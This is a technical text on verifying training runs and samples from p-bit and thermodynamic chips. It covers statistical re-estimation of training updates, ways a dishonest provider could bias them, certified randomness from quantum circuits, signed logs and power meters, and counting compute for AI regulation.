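AFTUNE accepts small floating-point differences. Badash and colleagues' exact simulation of GPU arithmetic could make this tolerance unnecessary once it covers complete models. Both approaches assume that the values at the start of a block determine the values at its end, which is not true when training uses a noisy chip.

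### The Boltzmann learning rule

The standard way to train a p-bit network is to compare averages from the training data with averages from the network. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a state's probability is −E(m) − ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all states. If Jᵢⱼ rises slightly, −E(m) changes at the rate mᵢmⱼ, and ln Z changes at the rate of the network's average of mᵢmⱼ. To make the training data more probable, the trainer therefore changes each coupling and bias by

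ΔJᵢⱼ = η(⟨mᵢmⱼ⟩_data − ⟨mᵢmⱼ⟩_model)

Δhᵢ = η(⟨mᵢ⟩_data − ⟨mᵢ⟩_model)

The angle brackets stand for averages, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For the data average, the chip clamps the visible p-bits at training examples and samples any hidden p-bits. For the model average, it lets all the p-bits run freely.

In the two-p-bit network with a coupling of 1, the model average of m₁m₂ is 0.76. Suppose the two values agree in 95% of the training examples, so the data average is 0.90. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises the coupling by 0.014. The updates shrink as the model average approaches 0.90, which it reaches at a coupling of 1.47.

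The chip can only estimate the model average from samples. With 100 independent samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.065, so the update of 0.014 has a standard error of 0.0065. If the network has hidden p-bits, the data average is noisy too.

### Training with p-bits

Kaiser, Borders and colleagues trained a network of five physical p-bits in *Hardware-aware in situ learning based on stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions* (2021). The p-bits use magnetic tunnel junctions, which are tiny magnetic components. Heat makes the resistance of these junctions jump between two values. Of the earlier physical p-bit networks surveyed by Wanless and colleagues, this is the only one trained on its own hardware.

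The network had to learn a full adder, a logic circuit that adds three bits and returns a sum bit and a carry bit. This meant spending equal time in each of the eight states in the adder's truth table and none in the other 24. Fifteen capacitors stored the ten couplings and five biases as voltages. A circuit continually adjusted each voltage according to the difference between the correlation in the truth table and the current product of the two p-bits. The voltages changed slowly enough to average over many random flips.

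After 3,000 seconds, the eight correct states were the most frequent, and the KL divergence from the target was about 0.2. If that figure is in nats and the eight states were equally frequent, the network was in one of them about 82% of the time.

The junctions did not follow the ideal p-bit formula, so Kaiser and colleagues repeated the training with emulated junctions that followed it closely. Both networks learned about equally well, but their couplings were clearly different. When the team calculated the Boltzmann distribution for the couplings learned on the real junctions, only two of the eight correct states stood out, because training had adapted the couplings to the faults of those devices.

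A verifier who re-estimates the averages with ideal p-bits would therefore find errors in an honest run. The verifier needs either the original device or the response curve of each p-bit, which the clamping tests described earlier can provide. In the full-adder experiment, the team logged all 15 voltages and all five outputs 1,000 times a second. A verifier could use such a log to recalculate how the voltages should have changed and separately test whether the p-bits flipped with the right probabilities.

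Digital p-bits have trained much larger networks. In *Training Deep Boltzmann Networks with Sparse Ising Machines*, Niazi, Aadit and colleagues (2023) used an FPGA with 4,264 p-bits and 30,404 adjustable parameters. Trained on 60,000 images, the network recognized handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy. The FPGA produced the samples, and an ordinary processor calculated the averages and updated the weights.

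Each training update used 50 images, with 100,000 sweeps for the data average and another 100,000 for the model average. The full run of 120,000 training updates took about 20 hours. At the measured rate of 64 billion p-bit updates a second, sampling accounts for only about 27 minutes of that. Much of the rest went to moving and converting data between the FPGA and the processor.

Because these p-bits use pseudorandom generators, a verifier could in principle repeat the run from its seeds. But software on the ordinary processor started and stopped the p-bits, and at 15 million sweeps a second, a timing difference of one microsecond adds or removes 15 sweeps. To make the run exactly repeatable, the FPGA would have to count the sweeps and stop the p-bits itself.

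### Why honest runs end with different weights

Because of physical noise, two honest runs from the same starting weights get slightly different averages in the first step, so they begin the second step with different couplings. They then sample from different distributions, and each step adds more noise.

In the two-p-bit example, the learning rule limits the drift. When the coupling is too high, the model average is too high as well, and the next updates tend to lower the coupling. The coupling eventually fluctuates around 1.47 with a standard deviation of about √(η/2K), where K is the number of independent samples per update. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is 0.022, so two honest runs typically differ by about 0.03 however long they last.

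Hidden p-bits can make the difference much larger. Reversing the sign of a hidden p-bit's bias and all its couplings doesn't change the distribution of the visible p-bits. Training usually starts with couplings near zero, so early noise can determine which of the two versions a run approaches. One honest run may end with a coupling of +1 where another has −1, and a network with many hidden p-bits has a huge number of equivalent solutions.

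Comparing the performance of the finished models instead would reveal little about how the prover trained them. Niazi and colleagues found that accuracy improved little beyond about 10,000 sweeps per update. A prover who charged for 100,000 sweeps per update but ran 10,000 could therefore deliver a model that performs about as well.

### Re-estimating single updates

Although the complete path is unpredictable, each step has a predictable average once its starting weights are known. This makes it possible to combine AFTUNE's commitments and random checks with the statistical tests for averages. The procedure below is a reconstruction from those known parts, and none of the training experiments described here tested it:

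1. Before the run, the parties fix the starting weights, the data and their order, the learning rate, and the number of sweeps and starting states for each average.
2. At every step, the prover saves the weights, the estimated averages and the resulting update, and sends the verifier a hash of them.
3. After the run, the verifier picks steps at random, and the prover reveals the saved values for those steps.
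4. For each chosen step, the verifier repeats the digital arithmetic exactly. It then loads the saved weights into a trusted sampler, estimates the averages again, and checks whether the prover's averages lie within their sampling error.

The record must include any momentum, a running total of earlier updates that many training programs add to each new update. The weights, momentum and two sets of averages for the network that Niazi and colleagues trained take about 1 megabyte per step at 64 bits per number, or 117 gigabytes for the whole run. Saving every sweep would take about 13 terabytes.

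The verifier must also load the same rounded weights as the chip. Niazi and colleagues kept 64-bit weights on the processor but rounded them to multiples of 0.125 before sending them to the FPGA, so a verifier who sampled from the 64-bit weights would be testing a different network.

Suppose the prover runs 100,000 sweeps for each average in a network of this size, and that the product mᵢmⱼ has an autocorrelation of 0.98 from one sweep to the next, decaying exponentially. The sweeps are then equivalent to about 1,000 independent samples. For a coupling whose averages are near zero, each average has a standard error of 0.032, and the difference between the data and model averages has a standard error of 0.045.

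The prover recorded a difference of 0.10 for this coupling. The verifier used 100 times as many sweeps and got 0.03. The gap of 0.07 is 1.6 standard errors, which is unremarkable. If the verifier had treated the 100,000 sweeps as independent, it would have calculated a standard error of 0.0045, found a gap of 16 standard errors, and accused an honest prover.

One step also contains 30,404 such comparisons, so keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% raises the threshold to 4.8 standard errors. An error in a single coupling therefore has to reach about 0.21 to meet that threshold.

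Summing the squared errors over all the weights, as in the test for averages, is more sensitive to widespread faults such as too few sweeps. But the errors of different weights are correlated because they come from the same samples, so the verifier can't rely on the usual formula for how much the total should vary. Instead, it can divide its own samples into 100 runs of the promised length and measure how much the total varies among them.

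### A bias too small to see in one step

A dishonest prover might add 0.005 to the recorded difference for one coupling at every step. This is only a ninth of a standard error in a single step, but the verifier can detect it by averaging the gaps for that coupling over many steps.

For this purpose, the verifier should check many steps with few samples each. If it uses as many sweeps per step as the prover did, the average gap reaches 4.8 standard errors after about 3,600 steps, or 3% of the run. With 100 times as many sweeps per step, it would need about 1,800 steps, but it would do more sampling than the entire training run.

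The time needed for checking also depends on the verifier's hardware. Checking 3,600 steps would take about 100 hours on an ordinary processor, at the speed Niazi and colleagues measured for their faster software version. A second FPGA like theirs could draw the samples in less than a minute, not counting the time to load weights and read results. The verifier can run many checks in parallel because each starts from its own saved weights.

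The harm from the bias depends on the coupling. For a coupling between two visible p-bits, the learning rule counteracts the bias, and the coupling settles where the model's correlation is 0.005 too high. In the two-p-bit example, this raises the final coupling from 1.47 to 1.50. Some combinations of couplings to hidden p-bits have little effect on the visible distribution, so the learning rule barely corrects changes to them. With the learning rate of 0.003 and momentum of 0.6 that Niazi and colleagues used, the bias could shift such a combination by 4.5 over 120,000 updates, compared with about 0.1 from the noise in an honest run.

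The prover can also bias training by running a step twice and keeping the update it prefers, without falsifying any average. If it always keeps the update with the higher value for a particular coupling, it shifts that coupling's average by about 0.56 standard errors. A verifier who suspects this coupling would see a gap of four standard errors after about 100 checked steps. If the prover instead selects for a secret combination of thousands of weights, each weight shifts far less and the bias is much harder to find.

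### Bias from poor mixing

An honest run can also have biased updates if its samples come from a network that has not mixed. In the earlier example, two p-bits have a coupling of 3, and the first has a bias of 0.5. If the training data come from exactly this network, the first p-bit is +1 in 73% of them. A trainer could keep the coupling fixed and learn only the bias, drawing each model sample by starting the network at (−1, −1) and running 100 sweeps.

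At the correct bias of 0.5, these short runs give +1 only 52% of the time, so the rule keeps raising the bias. The bias stops rising near 0.88, where a run of 100 sweeps gives the desired 73%. A fully mixed run with that bias would give 85%.

More samples do not remove this error, because every sample comes from a run of the same length. If the verifier re-estimates the average with fully mixed samples, it gets 0.70 where the prover recorded about 0.46, and it rejects an honest run. If it uses the prover's starting state and 100 sweeps, the two estimates agree. The trained network is suitable for anyone who samples from it in the same way, but not for someone who expects samples from its Boltzmann distribution.

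As in a sampling test, the specification has to give the starting states, the number of sweeps, and which sweeps count towards the averages. In a common variant called persistent contrastive divergence, each training step starts from the p-bit states at the end of the previous step, so the prover also has to save those states. This takes only 533 bytes for 4,264 p-bits.

A count of sweeps per update also doesn't show how the sweeps are divided among images. Niazi and colleagues split the 100,000 sweeps for the data average among 50 images, so each image got 2,000. Their network's accuracy fell markedly when they used 1,000 sweeps or fewer per update, and they took about 10,000 sweeps as the mixing time of the network as a whole. The hidden p-bits may mix at a different speed when an image is clamped, so the parties should specify and test the two averages separately.

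The number of sweeps a network needs can also grow during training as the couplings get stronger. In Extropic's simulations of a single large Boltzmann network, the mixing time rose until about the 20th pass through the data. The updates then became inaccurate, and the generated images got worse. A verifier who tests mixing only on the first checkpoints would miss this, so the random checks should include late steps.

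Extropic's denoising model avoids much of the problem with a penalty on couplings that slow mixing. After each pass through the data, the training program measures the autocorrelation and strengthens the penalty, weakens it or leaves it unchanged. On a physical chip, this measurement would be noisy, and two honest runs could adjust the penalty differently when the autocorrelation is close to a threshold. The verifier should accept the recorded adjustment if it follows from the recorded autocorrelation, then test the autocorrelation as it would any other average.

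### When the chip solves for the update

A thermodynamic chip can also help to train an ordinary neural network. In standard gradient descent, a trainer changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g, which describes how the error responds to each weight. Natural gradient descent also takes into account how strongly each change affects the model's outputs. It finds the update x by solving

Fx = g

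where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures those effects.

For the two-p-bit network with one adjustable coupling, F is a single number, 1 minus the square of the average of m₁m₂. At a coupling of 1, F is 0.42 and g is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14, so the natural gradient step is 0.14 / 0.42 = 0.33. A second step brings the coupling to 1.46, close to its final value of 1.47. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reached only 1.014 after its first step.

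With many weights, solving this system takes a lot of computation on a digital computer. In *Thermodynamic Natural Gradient Descent*, Donatella, Duffield and colleagues (2024) propose solving it on an analog device instead. A digital processor calculates g and F at intervals, while the device continuously moves towards the solution. The researchers tested the method numerically on classification and on fine-tuning a language model.

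To check a step, the verifier can recompute g from a saved checkpoint and run a residual check on the device's recorded answer, x. The check uses the product Fx, which the verifier can calculate directly from the training data with about as much compute as a few more gradient calculations. This avoids writing out F, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights. If x passes, the verifier accepts it as the chip's contribution and requires an exact match for the weights computed from it.

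However, the device may not have reached the solution when the processor reads it. Suppose F is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1, and g is (2, 0.1), so the exact solution is (1, 1). If the device starts at zero and relaxes at rates equal to those entries, after one unit of time it has reached only (0.86, 0.10) on average. The residual is 14% of the length of g, even though the device has worked correctly.

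Donatella and colleagues' method matches natural gradient descent only for certain settings, so a specification can legitimately call for such an early reading. The verifier then has to compare x with its expected value at that time. Calculating that value requires the device's starting point, its relaxation rates and the exact time of the reading. The device keeps running while g and F change, so each step starts from the state where the previous one ended.

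As in any linear system, the residual can also be small when the error in x is large, here in directions where F is small. The verifier can detect more by comparing the error in each direction with the noise in that direction. For an average of 10,000 independent samples at a temperature of 1, a deliberate shift of 1 in a direction where F is 0.001 is 3.2 standard errors. A prover could move the weights far by repeating a smaller shift at every step, so the verifier should also average the errors in x over many steps, particularly in the directions where F is small.

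## Showing that samples are fresh and came from the claimed chip

A verifier who has confirmed that samples follow the specified distribution still doesn't know when the prover drew them, which device produced them, or how much work they took. Samples stored last year have the same distribution as samples drawn today. A GPU running Gibbs sampling can also pass every practical test of the distribution if no practical test can distinguish its pseudorandom generator's output from real randomness, because a test that exposed the GPU's samples would also expose the generator. Tests that use only the samples, such as those Hangleiter and colleagues studied, require no assumptions about how a device works, so they can't identify it.

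### When the origin matters

A customer who only wants correct samples has no reason to care where they came from, unless the provider sends the same samples twice. If a customer averages 20,000 samples and the second half repeats the first, the standard error is 41% larger than the customer thinks. Repeats are easy to catch on a large network, because two independent samples from 100 fair-coin p-bits practically never match.

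The origin of the samples matters more when someone uses them as secret random numbers. A provider who kept a copy, or who generated the samples from a known seed, can work out every encryption key a customer makes from them. In a lottery, a provider who drew the numbers early could sell them before ticket sales close.

Freshness also matters to parties who want to count chips and work. In the earlier example, a state says its cluster spent a month generating images. If it could submit images it had stored beforehand, it could use the cluster for a month of undeclared training.

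### Certified randomness from quantum circuits

The best-developed way to show that random numbers are new uses a quantum computer. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, demonstrated it on a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine that they accessed over the internet:

1. The client generates random quantum circuits and sends them to the server.
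2. The server runs each circuit once and returns a string of 56 bits before a deadline.
3. The client later picks some of the answers at random and uses supercomputers to calculate how probable each returned string was for its circuit.

The client calculates a cross-entropy score by multiplying the average of these probabilities by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits, and subtracting 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit produces its four possible strings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. An honest server's strings have an average probability of 0.365, so its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. A server that picks strings without looking at the circuit scores 0. A server could score 1 by always returning the most likely string, but it would have to simulate the circuit to find that string. For large random circuits, a perfect quantum computer also scores about 1.

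A high cross-entropy score doesn't prove that the whole distribution is correct, as the counterexample by Bouland and colleagues showed. Here the score only has to show that the strings depend on circuits the server has just received, and the deadline has to rule out simulation. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would need about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly. In the 2.2 seconds that the client allowed on average, it could produce an imitation with a score of about 0.02. Four Frontiers could reach about 0.09, but the client required 0.3.

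The quantum computer returned 30,010 valid samples in 18 hours. The client checked 1,522 of them and found a score of 0.32. The team divided this check among four supercomputers. By the paper's figures, it would take about 42 hours on all of the Frontier supercomputer, and checking every sample would take 35 days.

From this result, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy, which measures how hard the output is to guess. If the best guess is right with probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p) bits. That is only 4% of the 1.68 million bits returned, and a server could produce it by running 1,297 of the circuits honestly. The figure is low because they assumed that a dishonest server has a perfect quantum computer for those circuits and the computing power of four Frontier supercomputers to imitate the rest, and because they allowed an error of only one in a million. If the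 server has the power of six Frontiers instead, the certified share rounds to zero.

These results also assume that a dishonest server either runs a circuit honestly or simulates it by the best known method. The client discarded batches that failed or arrived late, without penalizing the server.

Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, closed that gap by giving late answers a score of zero. They also shortened the time for imitation by having the client send each circuit one layer at a time and hold back the last instruction, which specifies how the server should measure each qubit. The quantum computer keeps its state intact for about 0.9 seconds until that instruction arrives, then has to answer within milliseconds.

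| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits used | 56 | 64 |
| Average time for imitating one circuit | 2.15 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Circuits sent | 60,952 | 23,651 |
| Answers checked | 1,522 | 11,961 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.32 | 0.586 |

The second experiment certified min-entropy equal to 53% of the returned bits against a server with five times the computing power of the Aurora supercomputer, but with a larger allowed error of one in a thousand. The team gives numerical evidence, but no proof, that a server gains little by starting its simulation before the last instruction arrives.

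The short deadline also limits where the server can be. Light travels about 9,000 kilometres in 30 milliseconds, so to allow for the round trip, the machine that answers must be within 4,500 kilometres of the client. In the experiment, the client's computer was connected to the quantum computer's control system by Ethernet. Certifying a distant machine's position would need timing stations that nobody has built for this purpose. Even with those stations, any sufficiently fast quantum computer within range would pass, though Liu and colleagues argue that only the machine they used can currently do so.

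Certified bits are not secret, because the server has seen them. The second protocol therefore combines them with the client's private, imperfect random bits to produce bits that are nearly uniform and unknown to the server.

### A record that anyone can check

In both experiments, the client knows that the circuits were new and the answers arrived on time, but a third party has to take the client's word for it. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, propose using a blockchain as a public clock and a source of challenges:

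1. The client hashes the newest block together with an input and a label for the session, then derives the circuits from the result. Nobody could have known the circuits before the block appeared, and anyone can derive them again later.
2. The provider runs the circuits and posts its answers to the blockchain within a fixed number of blocks.
3. The verifier derives the circuits again, checks the timing and the cross-entropy score, and makes sure that there is no earlier answer for the same session.
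4. The verifier combines the answers with a second random input, which the provider could not have known when it posted them, to produce nearly uniform bits.

Blockchain applications such as lotteries now often use verifiable random functions, which turn an input into a random-looking number with a proof that the calculation is correct. However, the same input always gives the same number, so someone who colludes with the provider can try many inputs privately and submit the one with the best result. With quantum sampling, trying an input in advance doesn't reveal its later output. The client also can't run several sessions and choose the result it prefers, because only the first posted answer counts.

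The protocol uses rejection sampling to turn uniform bits into samples from a chosen distribution. For the two-p-bit network with a coupling of 1, the verifier would draw one of the four states uniformly. It would always keep (+1, +1), the most likely state, and keep each of the others in proportion to its probability, for example (−1, −1) 37% of the time. It would redraw until it kept a state, which takes 2.6 draws on average. Yeoh and colleagues prove that small errors in the uniform bits cause only a limited error in the result. In this example, a total variation distance of 0.001 from uniform in the draws leads to a distance of at most 0.005 from the chosen distribution in the result.

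This method is unsuitable for most large p-bit networks. For n p-bits, the average number of draws is 2ⁿ times the probability of the most likely state. In the earlier example of 100 unconnected p-bits that are each +1 with probability 98%, that is about 2 × 10²⁹ draws. The verifier also needs to know the relative probabilities of the states and the highest of them. A more practical option would be to use the certified bits to seed a machine with pseudorandom p-bits. Anyone could then replay the run, and nobody could have computed its samples before the seed existed. However, the samples would no longer come from physical noise in a chip.

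The paper contains proofs but no experiment of its own. Its main theorem covers an honest verifier facing a dishonest client and provider. It relies on the same restricted model of cheating as the first quantum experiment, and it assumes honest block timestamps and unpredictable block hashes.

Blocks usually appear seconds or minutes apart, so a blockchain can't supply the measurement instruction just milliseconds before the answer is due. Yeoh and colleagues suggest running several quantum computers in parallel to reduce the average time per circuit, and expect that validation could then take less than one GPU-hour. They also describe a possible replacement based on a search problem whose answers are easy to check, but it requires more reliable quantum computers than exist today.

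### What carries over to p-bit chips

A verifier can easily give a p-bit chip a fresh challenge by choosing random couplings or deriving them from a new block. Z1 would have 215,904 coupling parameters, so even if each could take only two values, an operator could store answers for only a negligible share of the possible networks. Correct samples would therefore show that someone computed them after the challenge. But the challenge doesn't show that samples from a customer's own network are fresh, because stored samples remain correct as long as the network is unchanged.

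Random couplings also don't rule out simulation. Liu and colleagues note in the first quantum paper that classical computation alone cannot certify randomness. A GPU can run the same Gibbs sampling as a p-bit chip, as Extropic's simulator does. Unlike D-Wave's proof of quantum work, a deadline-based check of a p-bit chip can therefore rely only on the chip being faster than any hardware simulating it.

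*SIMPL Systems* (Rührmair, 2009) sets out, in theory, how a verifier could identify a device by its speed advantage over simulations and copies. SIMPL stands for "SIMulation Possible, but Laborious". The owner publishes a full description of the device so that anyone can simulate it, but any simulation or copy must take more than twice as long as the device to answer. The verifier sends random challenges, times the answers, and later checks them by simulation. *Hardware-Based Public-Key Cryptography with Public Physically Unclonable Functions* (2009) describes a similar device with a much larger speed advantage, and simulating it takes a very long time even with ample computing power.

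A SIMPL device always gives the same answer to the same challenge, so the verifier can require an exact match. With a p-bit chip, the verifier would have to compare averages or energies statistically. A SIMPL device must also be impossible to copy, whereas two Z1 chips with the same couplings are supposed to behave alike, so passing the test would at best identify the type of chip. Small manufacturing differences might serve as a fingerprint, as they do in physically unclonable functions, but Yeoh and colleagues point out that machine learning can imitate some of these devices. A p-bit's smooth response curve would probably be easy to learn, and drift could make a genuine chip fail to match its fingerprint.

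It isn't yet clear that Z1 will be much faster than digital hardware. At Extropic's quoted 50 million sweeps a second, it would be 50 times as fast as the million-p-bit FPGA machine running within its timing limits. At the 1 to 10 million sweeps a second that Amico and colleagues expect, it would be 1 to 10 times as fast. The FPGA that Niazi and colleagues used does 15 million sweeps a second on a network of a few thousand p-bits, which is faster than Z1 would be at those lower rates. A custom digital chip might be faster still.

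An imitator can also divide the work among slower machines, since 50 of them can draw 50 independent samples as quickly as one machine that is 50 times as fast. Rührmair suggests a feedback loop in which each answer determines the next challenge. On a p-bit chip, a hash of each sample could set the biases for the next run, so the runs would have to happen one after another. A chain lasting several seconds would also make ordinary internet delays unimportant.

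Reprogramming would reduce the chip's speed advantage. If each bias takes 8 bits, sending Z1 a full set over a 25.6-gigabit link would take 84 microseconds, four times as long as 1,000 sweeps at 50 MHz. The verifier should therefore change only a small part of the network at each step. It also has to choose a network that needs the full number of sweeps to mix. If 100 sweeps are enough, an imitator can stop there while the chip runs 1,000.

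### Noise tests, signed logs and power meters

The usual way to assess a physical noise source is to model, measure and then monitor it. The US standard for this is NIST's Special Publication 800-90B (2018). The developer explains where the noise comes from, and a laboratory estimates its min-entropy from a long series of raw outputs. A p-bit that is +1 in half of its readings can supply at most 1 bit of min-entropy per reading, and one that is +1 in 73% of them at most 0.45 bits.

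The device also runs health tests during use. One test counts how many times in a row the same value appears, and another counts how often a value appears within a fixed window, such as 1,024 bits. For a fair coin, the chance that 30 further tosses all match the first is about one in a billion, so 31 identical readings in a row would be a reasonable alarm threshold for a single p-bit. A chip with as many p-bits as Z1, all producing fair coin tosses at 50 MHz, would produce runs of that length by chance more than 6,000 times a second. Keeping false alarms to about one a day would require a threshold of about 60 identical readings.

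Health tests can detect a noise circuit that is stuck or badly biased, but a good pseudorandom generator would pass them. In the second quantum paper, Liu and colleagues warn that if someone has tampered with a noise source or its model is incomplete, fixed processing of the output can't guarantee that the result is unpredictable. The user therefore has to trust the manufacturer and everyone who has handled the chip.

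A chip could also sign a log of its work. For each job, it would record the couplings, the number of sweeps and a hash of the samples, then sign the record with a key stored inside the chip. Extropic's announcement of Z1 doesn't mention such a feature. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system for GPUs, in which independent operators run language models and check one another's work.

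As in the training system AFTUNE, the operator commits to its intermediate results by hashing them before anyone chooses which to inspect. It combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called a Merkle root, and signs it. To reveal one result out of a million, it has to supply only about 20 other hashes. Inference and checking jobs look alike, so the operator can't tell when it would be safe to skip the work. On a sampling chip, the verifier would check the revealed records statistically, as in the procedure for training runs.

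A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the key holder signed it. To conclude that the samples came from the p-bits, the verifier must also trust that the key has not leaked and that the signing circuit reads the p-bits directly. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about trusted execution environments, which can leak secrets through timing and make users depend on the manufacturer.

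To date a log entry, the verifier can send the chip a new random number to include in it, which shows that the chip signed the entry after receiving the number. If the operator then posts the signature publicly, the time of posting shows the latest the chip could have signed. If each entry also included a running count, a gap in the count would reveal deleted entries.

Power measurements can help rule out imitation by a GPU. Extropic estimates from simulations of image generation that a GPU needs 10,000 times as much energy as Z1. If so, imitating one chip at full speed would take up to 10 kilowatts instead of less than one watt, and a power meter on a sealed box would reveal a GPU inside. The meter might not reveal an efficient digital chip, and it can't detect a cable to a GPU elsewhere. A timer at the site could limit the cable's length. An answer within 10 microseconds must come from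 less than 1.5 kilometres away, and a chip running at 50 MHz could do up to 500 sweeps in that time.

The verifier has to trust the meter, the timer and the seal. The meter must be on the chip's own power supply. Extropic estimates that the companion FPGA uses about 97% of the energy for Z1T, so a whole-system meter with a 3% error couldn't show whether Z1 was running.

### Counting work without floating-point operations

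Rules on AI often measure training in floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act treats more than 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a general-purpose model may need stricter oversight. Updating an analog p-bit involves no floating-point arithmetic, so a literal count would be zero. Regulators could instead count the operations a digital computer would need for the same job, but that count depends on the job.

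To sample from a network with 16 neighbours per p-bit, a digital computer has to simulate each update, which takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, or 32 operations, not counting the tanh and the random number. In Z1T, 32 updates only estimate an average that a digital computer can calculate with four multiplications, four additions and a tanh. Not counting the tanh, that is a quarter of an operation per update, 1/128 as many as for sampling.

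Extropic's planned cluster of a billion p-bits would perform 5 × 10¹⁶ updates a second at the quoted rate. It would reach the EU's threshold in 72 days if each update counts as 32 operations, or in 25 years if each counts as a quarter of an operation.

Other measures avoid this conversion:

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips multiplied by hours | The most work the hardware could have done | Doesn't show what the chips did |
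| P-bit updates, with the number of neighbours | The sampling steps performed | Includes updates that used out-of-date neighbour states |
| Independent samples | The useful output of a sampling job | Depends on the mixing time, which may be unknown |
| Energy | The electricity used | Changes with the chip design and includes supporting hardware |

A customer would usually want to pay for independent samples. For an agreement between states, chip-hours are probably the best starting point. Inspectors could calculate the most work the chips could have done from their number and tested speed, without trusting the operator's logs. They would have to count the floating-point operations of companion processors separately, since those processors may do much of the training.

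Finding the chips could be harder than multiplying their number by their speed. A billion p-bits would take about 3,700 Z1 chips. By Extropic's figures, these would fit on 232 accelerator cards or about 1,900 small plug-in sticks, and the chips themselves would draw less than 4 kilowatts. Inspectors looking for large buildings and heavy power use could easily miss the chips, and would have a better chance of counting them at the factory.
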